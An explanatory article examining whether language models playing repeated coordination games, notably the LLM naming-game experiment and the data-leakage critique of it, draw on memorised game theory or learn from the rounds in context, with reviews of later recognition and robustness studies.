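# Memorised game theory and in-context learning in language models that play repeated games

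## Repeated games and four ways a model could arrive at an equilibrium

A repeated game is a game that the same players play many times, seeing the results of earlier rounds before they choose again. Economists and psychologists use such games to study how people cooperate, compete and form shared habits, and in the past few years researchers have begun to have large language models play them. The models often play as if they had learned the game. They return to a choice that worked well, and whole groups of them can end up using the same option. But their training text includes textbooks and research papers about these games, so a model may have known the answer before the first round. Researchers disagree about how much of this play comes from the training text and how much from the rounds.

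### A game with three equilibria

Suppose two players each choose a letter, F or J, without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Game theorists call a single round with fixed choices and payoffs like these the stage game. These letters and payoffs appear in a sample prompt in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), whose experiment has since become the main subject of the disagreement. The table lists Player 1's points first.

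| | Player 2 plays F | Player 2 plays J |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays F | 100, 100 | −50, −50 |
| Player 1 plays J | −50, −50 | 100, 100 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. Both players choosing F is an equilibrium because a player who switched to J alone would drop from 100 points to −50. Both choosing J is an equilibrium for the same reason. Mismatched choices are not an equilibrium, since either player could gain 150 points by switching.

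There is also an equilibrium in which the players choose at random. Let q be the probability that Player 2 plays F. Player 1 can then expect, on average:

- from F: 100q − 50(1 − q) = 150q − 50
- from J: 100(1 − q) − 50q = 100 − 150q

The two letters are worth the same, 25 points each, when q is one half. Against a player who tosses a fair coin, no strategy does better than any other, so two coin-tossers are in equilibrium, though they earn a quarter of what a matched pair earns. At any other value of q, one letter is strictly better. Player 1 would always play that letter and Player 2 would do best to match it, which is one of the first two equilibria, so the game has exactly three.

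The coin-tossing equilibrium is also fragile, because a very small lean by one player makes one letter the better choice for the other. If Player 2 leans towards F by one percentage point, F is worth 26.5 points to Player 1 and J only 23.5.

Coordination games pay players for making the same choice, so they have several equilibria. The standard example is choosing which side of the road to drive on. Everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that neither is more efficient than the other. A convention is one of several equally good options that a whole population has come to use. People who cannot talk beforehand sometimes coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out to all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea famous. For example, two people who want to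 meet in a big city but haven't agreed on a place or time might both try the main square at noon.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium of the stage game, so a student can remember the equilibrium move from a textbook, unlike the right letter in the F/J game.

Repeating the F/J game greatly increases its number of equilibria. A strategy in a repeated game is a plan that specifies a move for every possible history of play. Both players always choosing F is an equilibrium, but so is any fixed sequence of matching letters, such as alternating F and J, that both follow regardless of what happens. A player who deviates alone gives up 150 points in that round and gains nothing later. Over 100 rounds there are 2<sup>100</sup> such sequences, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Two players who settle on F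 have reached one of an enormous number of equilibria, and the theory doesn't explain why they reached that one.

The definition of an equilibrium does not specify how players reach it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some human players may compute the equilibrium, some may drift towards it through short-sighted learning, and others may copy those around them or follow rules of thumb handed down by their culture. The same question arises for language models in a different form.

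### What the model has to go on

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers run a vast amount of text through the program and adjust the weights until it predicts the next token well. A token is a word or part of a word. Further training then usually turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. The weights are already fixed when a researcher has the model play a game.

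They stay frozen throughout the game, and in the usual set-up the model carries nothing over from one round to the next. Whatever it is to use about earlier rounds must be in the prompt, the text it receives each time. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, describe the routine. A script turns the payoff table into written rules, adds the history of play and a question, and sends the whole thing to each model. It then appends both choices and both scores to the history and goes round again. The prompt that Flint Ashery and colleagues used has the same ingredients:

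- the rules: two players, 100 rounds, the payoffs, and the aim of collecting as many points as possible given how the other player behaves
- a record of recent rounds (normally up to five) with both players' choices and the payoff, followed by the current score
- a request to state which letter Player 1 should pick

In the first round the record is empty.

The model outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and software picks one of those tokens. Usually it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, but a setting called temperature can change this. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so a model that gives F 51% and J 49% plays F in every round with that prompt, just as a model that is certain of F would.

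Since the model's weights do not change during the game, any learning must be in-context learning. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) defines this as generalising to a new task from a few examples in the input, with no update to the weights. In a repeated game, the examples are the past rounds, and in-context learning means that the record of those rounds changes what the model does next.

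### Four routes to a move

Recall is play based on knowledge of a known type of game, stored in the weights during pretraining. The model matches the rules in the prompt to coordination games as the literature describes them, and follows the advice that goes with them. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) describes this route as agents "mapping the payoff description to its pretraining knowledge of coordination games". Data leakage, or contamination, means that the training text includes the experiment used to test the model, or that experiment's result. Recall doesn't require leakage, since the training text could cover coordination games in general without including either. Naming a game also doesn't show that a model is playing by recall, since it might identify the F/J game and still choose its letter for other reasons.

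In the F/J game, recall gives the model a policy of finding a match and then keeping to it. To choose a letter, the model still has to check the record for where the match occurred. Play by recall therefore also depends on the history, so evidence that a model responds to earlier rounds does not rule out recall.

Payoff reasoning starts from the numbers in the prompt. A model that reasons this way doesn't need to know about coordination games, only to do the arithmetic above and guess what the other player will do. F is the better choice whenever the other player is more likely than not to play it. A match on F in the last round is some reason to think so, though how good a reason depends on who the other player is. In the first round the calculation ends in a tie. Whether a model's written explanation could have been part of this reasoning depends on the format of the answer. Flint Ashery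 and colleagues asked for the letter first and the reason after it. Models generate text in order, so the written reason cannot have helped to produce the letter, and any weighing of payoffs had to happen inside the computation that produced it.

Label preference is a tendency to favour one name, letter or list position whatever the payoffs. Researchers try to reduce it by shuffling the order of the options and using bland labels, such as the F and J chosen by Akata and colleagues. Any preference that remains can look like skill, because two copies of one model share it. If each copy picks F nine times in ten and ignores everything else in the prompt, the two match 82% of the time and average 73 points a round, compared with 25 for players who choose by coin toss. From outside, this is hard to distinguish from a focal point, which, unlike a label preference, depends on each player picking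 F because it expects F to stand out to the other.

The remaining way is to learn from the history. The model moves towards F because F appears in the record next to a gain, and it doesn't need to name the game or calculate anything from the rules. The simplest rule of this kind is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a choice after a good result and changes it after a bad one. A model could also build up something richer over many rounds, such as an estimate of how often the other player picks each letter.

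However, the record can affect a model's move without the model responding to results. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) stress that a model can reach the same answer by copying the pattern of a nearby example or by combining information from across the whole prompt. After a long run of matches on F, a model that merely continues the run will make the same move as one that responds to the 100 points beside each F, but only the second model has adjusted to how its choices turned out.

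### One move, four explanations

Now suppose that both players chose F in the last round, and the model chooses F again.

| Route | Why the model repeats F |
|---|---|
| Recall | Stored advice about coordination games is to keep to a choice that has matched |
| Payoff reasoning | If the other player is likely to repeat F, then F has the higher expected payoff |
| Label preference | The model favours F and would have played it anyway |
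| Learning from the history | F stands in the record beside a gain of 100 points |

All four routes predict the equilibrium move. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they make the same predictions about everything an observer can observe. For a model playing a game, the relevant prediction is the probability of each letter given each prompt. If two routes give the same probabilities for every prompt in an experiment, the moves cannot be used to distinguish them. Repeating the experiment would only estimate those shared probabilities more precisely.

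The four routes are equivalent only for a given set of observations, and a wider set can distinguish them. For example, a fixed preference for F predicts F even after a match on J, where the other three routes predict J. Recall and learning from the history are harder to distinguish, because both predict another J after a match on J. To separate them, an experimenter needs a situation where the textbook's advice and the record of results favour different letters.

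If recall and learning predict the same moves, those moves are not evidence for either explanation over the other. The phrase, which Barrie and Törnberg use in their title, therefore does not imply that a model relied on recall.

The routes can also work together. A model might choose its first move because of a slight preference for F, use stored knowledge to classify the game, and use the record of earlier rounds to work out which letter to play. An experiment may well show that one route contributes to a move without ruling out the others.

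### Learning as a product of training

The ability to learn from a prompt itself comes from pretraining, so asking whether a behaviour came from pretraining or from the prompt does not identify in-context learning. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes in-context learning as a learning algorithm that the model acquires during pretraining and then applies to the data in the prompt. According to the paper, this works only if the new task is not totally unrelated to the pretraining tasks. Label preferences and arithmetic also come from training, so all four routes depend on it.

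Knowledge of a particular game differs from a general ability to adjust to results. One way to make the distinction precise is to imagine the same model trained on the same text, minus every passage about coordination games and experiments with them. The original model was relying on those passages if its habit of repeating F after a match would disappear without them, but not if the habit would remain for the same reason.

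Research on a DNA model gives some support to the idea that in-context learning can exist without memorised game theory. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) showed that Evo2, which was pretrained only to predict the next letter in genetic sequences, can infer a hidden rule from examples in its input, and does better with more examples. Its training data contained no game theory or any other prose. But the rules turned one short string of symbols into another, with no payoffs and no second player, so the result leaves open whether a model can learn from payoffs without having read about games.

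The distinction between the two is not sharp. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) drew a similar one for models that sort texts into categories. In task recognition, the examples in the prompt only help the model identify a task it learned in pretraining, such as telling favourable film reviews from hostile ones. In task learning, the model picks up a pairing it has not met before, such as one between reviews and arbitrary symbols. They concede that even task learning might work by mapping the examples back to concepts from pretraining, which would make it an advanced form of recognition. The same uncertainty arises with games. "Stick with what works" applies to coordination games, but also to fishing spots, recipes and many other things, so a model could have learned it from almost any part of its training text.

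## The naming-game experiment and the dispute over data leakage

The F/J prompt comes from a version of the naming game, which researchers have used since the 1990s to study how a population comes to share a word. Flint Ashery and colleagues used it to test whether many copies of a language model, interacting in pairs, would settle on a shared name with nobody in charge. *Science Advances* published their results on 14 May 2025. Eleven days later, Barrie and Törnberg posted a critique arguing that the models might only be repeating text from their training data. Flint Ashery and colleagues replied in June.

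### The minimal naming game

In a naming game, randomly paired members of a population try to pick the same name for something, and none of them can see the whole population. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues introduced a stripped-down form in 2006, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. Its players, or agents, are a few lines of code, each with a list of names that starts out empty. At each step the program picks a speaker and a hearer at random, and they follow three rules:

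- The speaker picks a name at random from its list and sends it to the hearer. If the list is empty, the speaker invents a name.
- If the hearer already has that name, the meeting is a success, and both agents delete every other name they hold.
- If the hearer does not have it, the meeting is a failure, and the hearer adds the name to its list.

Suppose an agent holds the names F and J and hears F. It deletes J, and the speaker deletes any other names it had. Each can then send only F until another partner teaches it a new name.

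Baronchelli and colleagues give a short proof that the whole population settles on one name. From any starting point, one agent might speak twice to each of the others, using the same name every time. Each hearer knows the name by the second meeting and deletes any others. In a population of N agents this takes 2(N − 1) meetings, or 46 for a group of 24. Such a run has a tiny but nonzero probability p, so the chance that the population still disagrees after k stretches of that length is at most (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, which approaches zero as k grows.

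The proof does not show how agreement comes about in practice. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes simulations with 2,000 agents. The agents first invent about 1,000 different names, and nearly every meeting fails. The names then spread until the agents' lists begin to overlap, and the success rate climbs quite abruptly to 100%.

The deletion rule is essential to consensus. In a variant of the game, a successful pair deletes its other names only with probability β. *Non-equilibrium phase transition in negotiation dynamics* (2007) puts the threshold for consensus at β = 1/3. To see where this number comes from, suppose almost everyone knows only F, and one undecided agent knows both F and J. That agent's next partner will almost certainly know only F.

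- Half the time the undecided agent is the hearer. It hears F and deletes J with probability β.
- A quarter of the time it speaks and happens to pick F. Again it deletes J with probability β.
- A quarter of the time it speaks and picks J. The partner adds J to its list, which makes a second undecided agent.

On average, the number of undecided agents changes by 1/4 − 3β/4 per meeting, so it falls only if β is above 1/3. Below that threshold, J keeps spreading and two names stay in use indefinitely.

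### Twenty-four copies of one model

Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced these simple agents with language models, using 24 copies of the same model in each population. At every step, a script drew two copies at random, sent each the prompt, and compared the letters they chose. Both chose at once, so there was no speaker or hearer. The script listed the pool of ten letters in a new random order for each player every time. Each agent also saw a record of its own last five interactions.

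The prompt describes a game in which Player 1 faces the same Player 2 for 100 rounds, and it doesn't mention a population. But the script kept drawing new partners, and in a group of 24 the chance of meeting the same partner twice in a row is 1 in 23. The researchers also prompted the model for a letter and a reason but capped answers at six tokens, which leaves room for the letter and hardly any of the reason.

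The researchers tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, along with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are now old. They also asked the models questions about the rules, the payoffs and the record of play. Accuracy was nearly always above 80%, except that Llama 2 did badly at counting how often a player had used a letter.

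If all ten letters are equally likely at the start, two agents match one time in ten and lose 35 points on average. Groups of three of the four models had settled on a single letter by about population round 15, while Llama 2 groups took longer. *Indirect tipping* (2026), a later study of the same game, defines a population round as N pairings in a group of N agents. By that definition, 15 rounds in a group of 24 are 360 pairings, or 30 interactions per agent.

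The success rate rose along much the same curve as in the minimal naming game under the same constraints. This similarity is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any process in which agreement makes further agreement more likely tends to start slowly and then speed up.

The researchers tried larger groups only with Llama 3. Groups of 200 also reached consensus, in a similar number of population rounds. So did groups choosing from all 26 letters, but individual Llama 3 agents already strongly preferred A on their first move, so those groups had much less to coordinate.

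The team then tested how firmly a group holds to its convention. They cut the pool to two letters, Q and M, and filled every agent's memory with successful rounds on one of them. Then they added a committed minority, agents that always played the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of these agents that brought the whole group over to their letter.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
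|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In earlier experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. Sixteen of 24 agents is a majority, so the Llama 2 result can hardly be called a minority takeover of M. The numbers are also rough, because each test was run only ten times, or three times for Llama 3.

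The zero for Llama 3.1 is the oddest result. Every agent remembered only successes on Q, and there were no committed agents, yet the group quickly switched to M. Groups that began on M stayed there, and groups that started with empty memories also usually settled on M.

### Did the software delete names?

Barrie and Törnberg object, among other things, that the software all but guaranteed the result. By their account, two agents that match delete every other name from their lists, which makes another match on that name more likely. They therefore call it "trivial" that the model picks the name again, and they cite the line in NG_module.py that performs the deletion.

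The language models had no lists to delete from. The script offered them every letter in the pool at every interaction, whatever had matched before. Deletion would have been a serious problem if it had applied to them, because the minimal naming game depends on it so much. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention the deletion rule only in a supplementary passage on the theoretical model, which they ran for comparison. The README in the critics' own copy of the code, *AI-norms*, lists NG_module.py as one of two scripts for generating data from the theoretical game, while the language models run through a separate mode.

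The Llama 3.1 result is further evidence that a match on Q did not remove M from the agents' options, because a group whose members remembered only matches on Q still played M.

In *Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) confuse the matter by calling the deletion rule an integral part of the naming game and writing that it "is implemented accordingly", as if it had applied to the language models, which never lost an option. They argue that such a rule would not make consensus trivial anyway. After two agents match, each goes on to meet others who may have settled on something different, so the puzzle is how a group gets from many local agreements to a single one. That is a fair point about groups, but they would have answered the objection more directly by saying plainly that the rule did not apply to the models.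 The objection is still in the July 2025 version of the critique.

Even so, the models behaved rather as though they were following the rule. After a match in its first interaction, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated the matching letter 99.4% of the time, although nothing in the software required it to.

### The case for data leakage

Barrie and Törnberg's main objection offers an explanation. It can be laid out in four steps:

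1. The training text probably includes the research literature on coordination and conventions.
2. The models recognise the set-up in the prompt as a game of that kind.
3. They know that a player should repeat a successful choice, and that the game ends with everyone using the same option.
4. Agents acting on this knowledge would behave just like agents working out a convention for themselves, so the experiment cannot show which of these happened.

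To test whether models have the knowledge described in steps 2 and 3, Barrie and Törnberg used a recognition probe, meaning a question asked outside play. They gave 14 models the rules and payoffs from the original prompt, with no record of earlier rounds. They asked whether the set-up resembled any existing model or theory in social science, what the best move is after a success, and how the game will converge globally. They did this ten times per model, for a total of 140 answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked each answer on the three points and picked out a passage to justify each mark, and the researchers checked the marks by hand.

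Most models identified a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. They did less well at predicting convergence, though many predicted it correctly. In a sample answer, GPT-4.1 describes the set-up as a pure coordination game with symmetric payoffs and predicts that rational players will "lock in" to their first match. The answer does not mention the naming game.

These answers are good evidence that many models can describe the game correctly, but they show less clearly that the description comes from stored knowledge of coordination games. GPT-4.1 recommends repeating a success because any change risks turning a gain of 100 into a loss of 50, which a model could work out from the payoffs alone. The question about convergence is also leading, because it asks how the game will converge rather than whether it will.

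The critics' 14 models also included only one of the experiment's four, Llama 3, in the same version. The critics used a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did not test Llama 2 or the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1. A model that can write several paragraphs about a game also may not use the same knowledge when it has six tokens to name a letter.

Flint Ashery and colleagues anticipated this concern. They rewrote the prompt in two other styles, as a narrative and as bullet points, and replaced the letters that named the options with random six-character strings. The groups still converged. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that such changes help, and they are right to, because a model can still recognise the game from its payoffs, whatever the options are called.

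Barrie and Törnberg are less careful in the conclusions they draw. The title of their critique claims only observational equivalence, which favours neither explanation, but in the abstract they write that the results are "better explained by data leakage".

### A remembered outcome or a remembered rule

The models could have learned from their training text that groups playing this game end up sharing a name. They could also have learned a rule for a single player, such as repeating a choice that has matched. Ashery and colleagues have a strong case that the models were not reproducing a remembered outcome, but a much weaker one that they were not following a remembered rule.

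The original argument is correct that all ten letters have the same payoff, so a group could not learn from a textbook which one to settle on. But a player could still use recall to decide what to do after a match or a mismatch.

When agents choose between two letters, Q and M, an interaction has four possible outcomes, so a full memory of five interactions has 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 possible states. A table of the model's probability of choosing M in each state describes the agent completely, and researchers can run simulations from it without calling the model again. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses tables that Flint Ashery's group had extracted from four models in this way. Stored knowledge can therefore affect the group only by changing how an agent responds to the few rounds it remembers. An agent that knows that groups converge still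 has to choose between Q and M without any information about which letter the group is moving towards.

#### One opponent or many

Barrie and Törnberg took the models' predictions of global convergence as a sign that the models knew how the experiment would end. Ashery and colleagues noticed that the models seemed to assume a game between only two players. They gave eight models the same description, five times each, and asked whether the opponent was a single player or a whole population. The models chose a single player all 40 times. Claude 3 Opus, for example, wrote that a description of a population game would probably mention a different or random opponent each round.

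So the models in the probe were predicting that two partners would come to agree, which is much easier than predicting that 24 strangers would. This is good evidence that they weren't recalling how a population game turns out, but they could still be using other prior knowledge. Ashery and colleagues argue that they probably aren't, because most of the naming-game literature is about large populations. But two-player coordination games are standard textbook material, and the textbook advice is even more relevant when a model responds as though it has one steady partner.

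The belief might also change during play. In an earlier laboratory version of the game, several human participants said they had guessed at some point that they no longer had the same partner. Both probes left out the record of play, so neither could detect such a change in a model.

#### Locking in

Ashery and colleagues also point out that locking in to a first match would be bad for the group. If one pair locked in on F and another on J, the group would stay permanently divided. The groups did converge, so the agents cannot have followed GPT-4.1's advice exactly.

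However, a remembered rule could also cover failures. An obvious candidate is a form of win-stay, lose-shift in which a player keeps its letter after a match and switches to the letter the other player just used after a mismatch. Llama 3.1 agents did almost exactly this after their first interaction. But if every agent did it every time, the group would never agree. When an F player meets a J player, they swap letters, so the number of agents about to play each letter never changes.

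The result changes if both players instead toss a coin to choose between the two letters after a mismatch. The number of players using each letter then drifts up and down until chance eventually brings the group to full agreement. The group stays there because there are no more mismatches.

Convergence therefore depends on details that the probe did not cover, such as how an agent weighs one new failure against four older successes. The advice to repeat a success does not by itself explain why the groups agreed. The models may have learned a fuller rule from their training text, or they may have used the record in a way the advice doesn't describe.

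#### Committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues argue that the minority takeovers show the agents were not following a script. The groups responded to the committed agents, which a group heading for a fixed letter regardless of events would not have done. That seems right, and it is another good argument against the idea that the agents remembered the outcome.

They add, less convincingly, that agents who knew the standard advice would have stuck with the established convention. A player can follow advice to keep a choice that works and still drop one that has stopped working. Someone who believes they have a single partner, and sees that partner choose a different letter, has a reason to change too.

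One committed agent took over a Llama 3 group of 48, which fits this reading. An ordinary agent meets the committed one about once in 47 interactions. An agent that knew it was in a population would do best to ignore such a rare mismatch, but one that thinks its only partner has just switched might well follow. Llama 3's preference for M must also have helped, since it took six committed agents to switch a group in the opposite direction.

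#### The groups that switched by themselves

The paper's only real evidence against a remembered rule comes from the Llama 3.1 groups that abandoned Q unprompted. The first agent to play M had a memory full of successes with Q, so it would have played Q again if it had been following a rule of repeating a success.

Ashery and colleagues attribute the switch to complex interaction effects that differ from model to model. Interaction can explain how M spread, because each agent that played M caused a failure to which its partner could react. But it cannot explain the first departure from Q, which happened when every agent still had the same record and so must have come from the way the model itself responds to a run of successes on Q. Random slips are not a full explanation either, since groups that began on M also had slips but stayed on M. The most likely cause is something like a hidden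 preference for the label M, although the same model showed no significant preference between the two letters when its memory was empty. This result is therefore evidence against recall as a full explanation for Llama 3.1's behaviour, but it isn't evidence that the model was learning from its results.

#### What the two sides mean by emergence

In their reply, Ashery and colleagues accept that agents may repeat a success because of prior knowledge. They say this would be "a natural inference given our prompt" and not a problem. They can accept this because they define emergence as purely local interactions leading to agreement across a population without central direction. This definition doesn't depend on where the agents got their rule, so consensus also emerges in the minimal naming game, where the agents' rule is written into the code.

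Barrie and Törnberg set a stricter standard for calling a convention spontaneous. They want evidence that the models organise themselves as people do, rather than reproducing human behaviour described in their training data. The experiment supports the naming-game paper's claim about groups, but it doesn't show how each agent came to choose its letter.

### The comparison with economics students

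Barrie and Törnberg end by noting that research can change people's behaviour too. They write that economics students are more likely to reach equilibrium outcomes in coordination games, and describe this as a human form of data leakage. They cite *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?* (Carter and Irons, 1991), but that study used the ultimatum game, not a coordination game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything.

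*Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (Frank, Gilovich and Regan, 1993) describes an experiment in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If both players care only about money, the proposer should keep $9.99 and the other should accept the remaining cent. People rarely play this way, and the most common proposal is an even split. Economics majors came closer to the selfish prediction than other students in both roles. Frank and colleagues point out a possible flaw in the experiment. The students who had done better in a word game became the proposers, and economics majors may have been quicker to feel that a better score entitled them to a larger share.

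The study's conclusion fits the analogy even less well. Carter and Irons also asked whether economics teaches people to play this way or attracts people who already do. Frey and Meier (2003) quote them as answering that "economists are born, not made". If that is right, the students did not learn the behaviour from their textbooks, so there was no equivalent of data leakage.

Other research comes closer to what the critics had in mind. Frank and colleagues present preliminary evidence that exposure to economic theory makes people more self-interested, and Ifcher and Zarghamee found that even a brief lesson in standard economic assumptions had a measurable effect of this kind. These studies are about selfishness, not coordination. Ashery and colleagues say they chose a coordination game partly because, unlike the ultimatum game, it gives players no definite move to remember. When they informally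 tried the ultimatum game on language models in early 2024, most of the models gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

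## Whether recognising a game changes how a model plays it

A model that cites the literature on the ultimatum game has recognised the game, but it may have settled on its offer in some other way. Barrie and Törnberg's questions to models leave the same gap. For a model to play from memory, three things have to happen during play, and each needs its own evidence:

- The model recognises the game. A recognition probe can show that it is able to, but the probe asks it to look for a known game, and a playing prompt doesn't.
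- The model retrieves a recommendation. Good advice is weak evidence of this, because the model could have worked it out from the payoffs. Advice that fits the textbook game but not the game in the prompt is much stronger evidence.
- The model acts on the recommendation. To show this, an experimenter can make the game easier or harder to recognise, keep the payoffs fixed, and see whether play changes.

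Ashery and colleagues similarly argue in their reply that a model might recognise a game and still take the prompt literally, adding nothing from its training text. They think this is hard to test conclusively, but several experiments have now tested parts of it.

### How often models recognise an experiment

The largest count comes from *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of research that uses language models as simulated societies. Its September 2026 version covers 576 studies from 350 papers. The name stands for six requirements: profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. Unawareness means the models shouldn't know what the experiment is about.

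The researchers gave the studies' instructions to six frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and asked each to infer what the simulation was and how it should turn out. An answer counted only if it named the phenomenon and described the mechanism correctly. The models succeeded in 65.2% of cases, and far more often when the study used a classic strategic game.

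| Type of study | Number of studies | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, including the ultimatum game | 16 | 95.2% |
| Public goods and shared resources | 28 | 91.2% |
| Cooperation, reciprocity and trust | 29 | 77.1% |
| Coordination games | 8 | 63.3% |
| All studies | 576 | 65.2% |

The coordination figure is the most relevant to the naming game but the least reliable. There were only eight coordination studies, and every model's score on them is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that only five had usable instructions.

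In an earlier pilot with older models such as GPT-4o, the recognition rate was 50.8%. The researchers conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. That is plausible, but the pilot covered a different set of 39 papers, so the choice of studies may explain some of the increase.

A recognition rate also doesn't show how models play the games they recognise. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) introduces a test suite called SILICA and includes a contamination audit that relies mainly on the models' behaviour. The researchers put a fixed schedule of offers to each model to see which offers it accepts.

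### What the audit's reproductions show about awareness

The PIMMUR researchers also corrected the flaws in five published experiments and reran them. Several of the results shrank, but mostly for reasons other than awareness.

In a simulation of fake news, removing an instruction to show confirmation bias reduced the share of agents that ended up believing the news from 56% to 33%. In a version of the telephone game, messages degraded faster without an instruction to pass them on as accurately as possible. Both results are about how instructions in the prompt steer a model's behaviour.

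Two other reproductions changed several things at once. When reproducing a study of herd behaviour, the researchers replaced a count of other agents' answers with a conversation, and the model conformed to the group less often. When reproducing a study of how social networks grow, they replaced each agent's number of friends with impressions from conversations, and the network's overall shape stayed much the same.

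Only the social balance experiment included a separate test of awareness. The psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory holds that people try to avoid certain combinations of friends and enemies, such as being friends with two people who are enemies of each other. Groups of three Llama 3 agents ended in a balanced state 60.7% of the time in the original set-up and 34.4% in the corrected version. When the researchers made each correction separately, adding interaction had a negligible effect, giving the agents different personalities cut the balanced share by 14 percentage points, and the change meant to keep them unaware cut it by 26.

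However, that last change also removed information. The original prompt stated who was friends with whom, while in the new version the agents had to work this out from a group conversation. An agent that doesn't know A and B are enemies cannot take sides between them, whether or not it knows Heider's theory. A cleaner test would give every agent the same facts and mention the theory to only half of them.

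The transcripts are more suggestive. In the original version, agents often cited Heider's theory when deciding how to treat each other. In the new version, an agent that had befriended two agents who were enemies of each other typically remarked on the imbalance but kept both friends. So at least some agents had the information they needed to apply the theory and still did not follow it.

### Naming the experiment

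Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran classic psychology experiments on language models, varying only whether the prompt named the experiment or presented the same task as routine. One experiment was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant judges the length of lines after hearing several other people give the same wrong answer.

None of three models went along with the group when they weren't given the experiment's name. When they were, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B went along in 83.3% of trials, while two Llama models still almost never did. gpt-oss-120B often stated the correct line and then chose the group's answer, so it had not simply misjudged the lines. Bose also tested gpt-oss-120B for the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, and found that naming that experiment made no difference.

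A label can therefore change behaviour a great deal, but the effect depends on the model and the experiment. Even the result for gpt-oss-120B doesn't prove that recognition was the cause, because the label contained the word "conformity", which the model may have taken as an instruction to conform. Bose suggests testing this with a false label, for example by giving a conformity task the name of a different experiment.

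### The same payoffs in a different story

Studies of games usually change the description and keep the payoffs the same. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) call two descriptions payoff-equivalent if they offer the same choices with the same payoffs, apart from a change of labels. They read their results off the charts in an older study by Lorè and Heydari and ran no models themselves. Lorè and Heydari had described several games either as a business meeting or as a conversation between friends. The table gives the share of cooperative choices under each description, from 300 runs per entry.

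| Game | GPT-3.5: business / friends | GPT-4: business / friends | Llama 2: business / friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9% / 32% | 0% / 99% | 3% / 91% |
| Snowdrift | 13% / 34% | 0% / 99% | 14% / 93% |
| Stag Hunt | 17% / 34% | 82% / 100% | 57% / 100% |

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues measure a model's robustness as R = 1 − D/log 2, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its choices in the two stories. D is zero if the model chooses each option at the same rate in both stories, and log 2 if its choices never overlap. The rates in the table give a robustness in the Prisoner's Dilemma of about 0.05 for GPT-4 and about 0.94 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's choices changed less because it seldom cooperated in either story, so its higher score doesn't mean it is the better player.

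A change of story can be a good reason to play differently. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating gives the highest payoff if the other player also cooperates, and a friend may be more likely to do so. Expecting a friend to cooperate can't explain why GPT-4 played differently in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where betrayal always gives a higher payoff. In Snowdrift, it would be a reason not to cooperate, because that is the best reply to a cooperator. GPT-4 must have been responding to something besides the payoffs, such as an idea of how friends treat each other. But it isn't clear that it was recalling game theory, which gives the same answer for both stories.

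These models are now mainly of historical interest, but newer ones also respond to the description. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on stories about dangerous uses of AI, each with the structure of a known game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories, which had no explicit payoffs, both players cooperated 47% of the time. When the researchers removed the stories and gave only the payoffs, the players reached the equilibrium, mutual betrayal, 91% of the time on average.

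Models may do this because a bare payoff table is easier to recognise as a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the table also makes the arithmetic easier and removes the wars and accidents that gave the players a reason to hold back. When the researchers kept the stories and added the numbers, most of the GPT-5 family became much less cooperative, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast became more cooperative.

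Rewording a prompt can greatly change how a model plays, even when the change has nothing to do with recognising the game. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against itself. Each player's prompt described it as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. When the researchers changed this description from a paragraph to a bulleted list, cooperation fell by 76 percentage points. The largest gap between formats was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only about one point for DeepSeek V3.2. An experimenter who removes a game's name and sees a change in play therefore needs a control, such as an equally large rewording that keeps the name.

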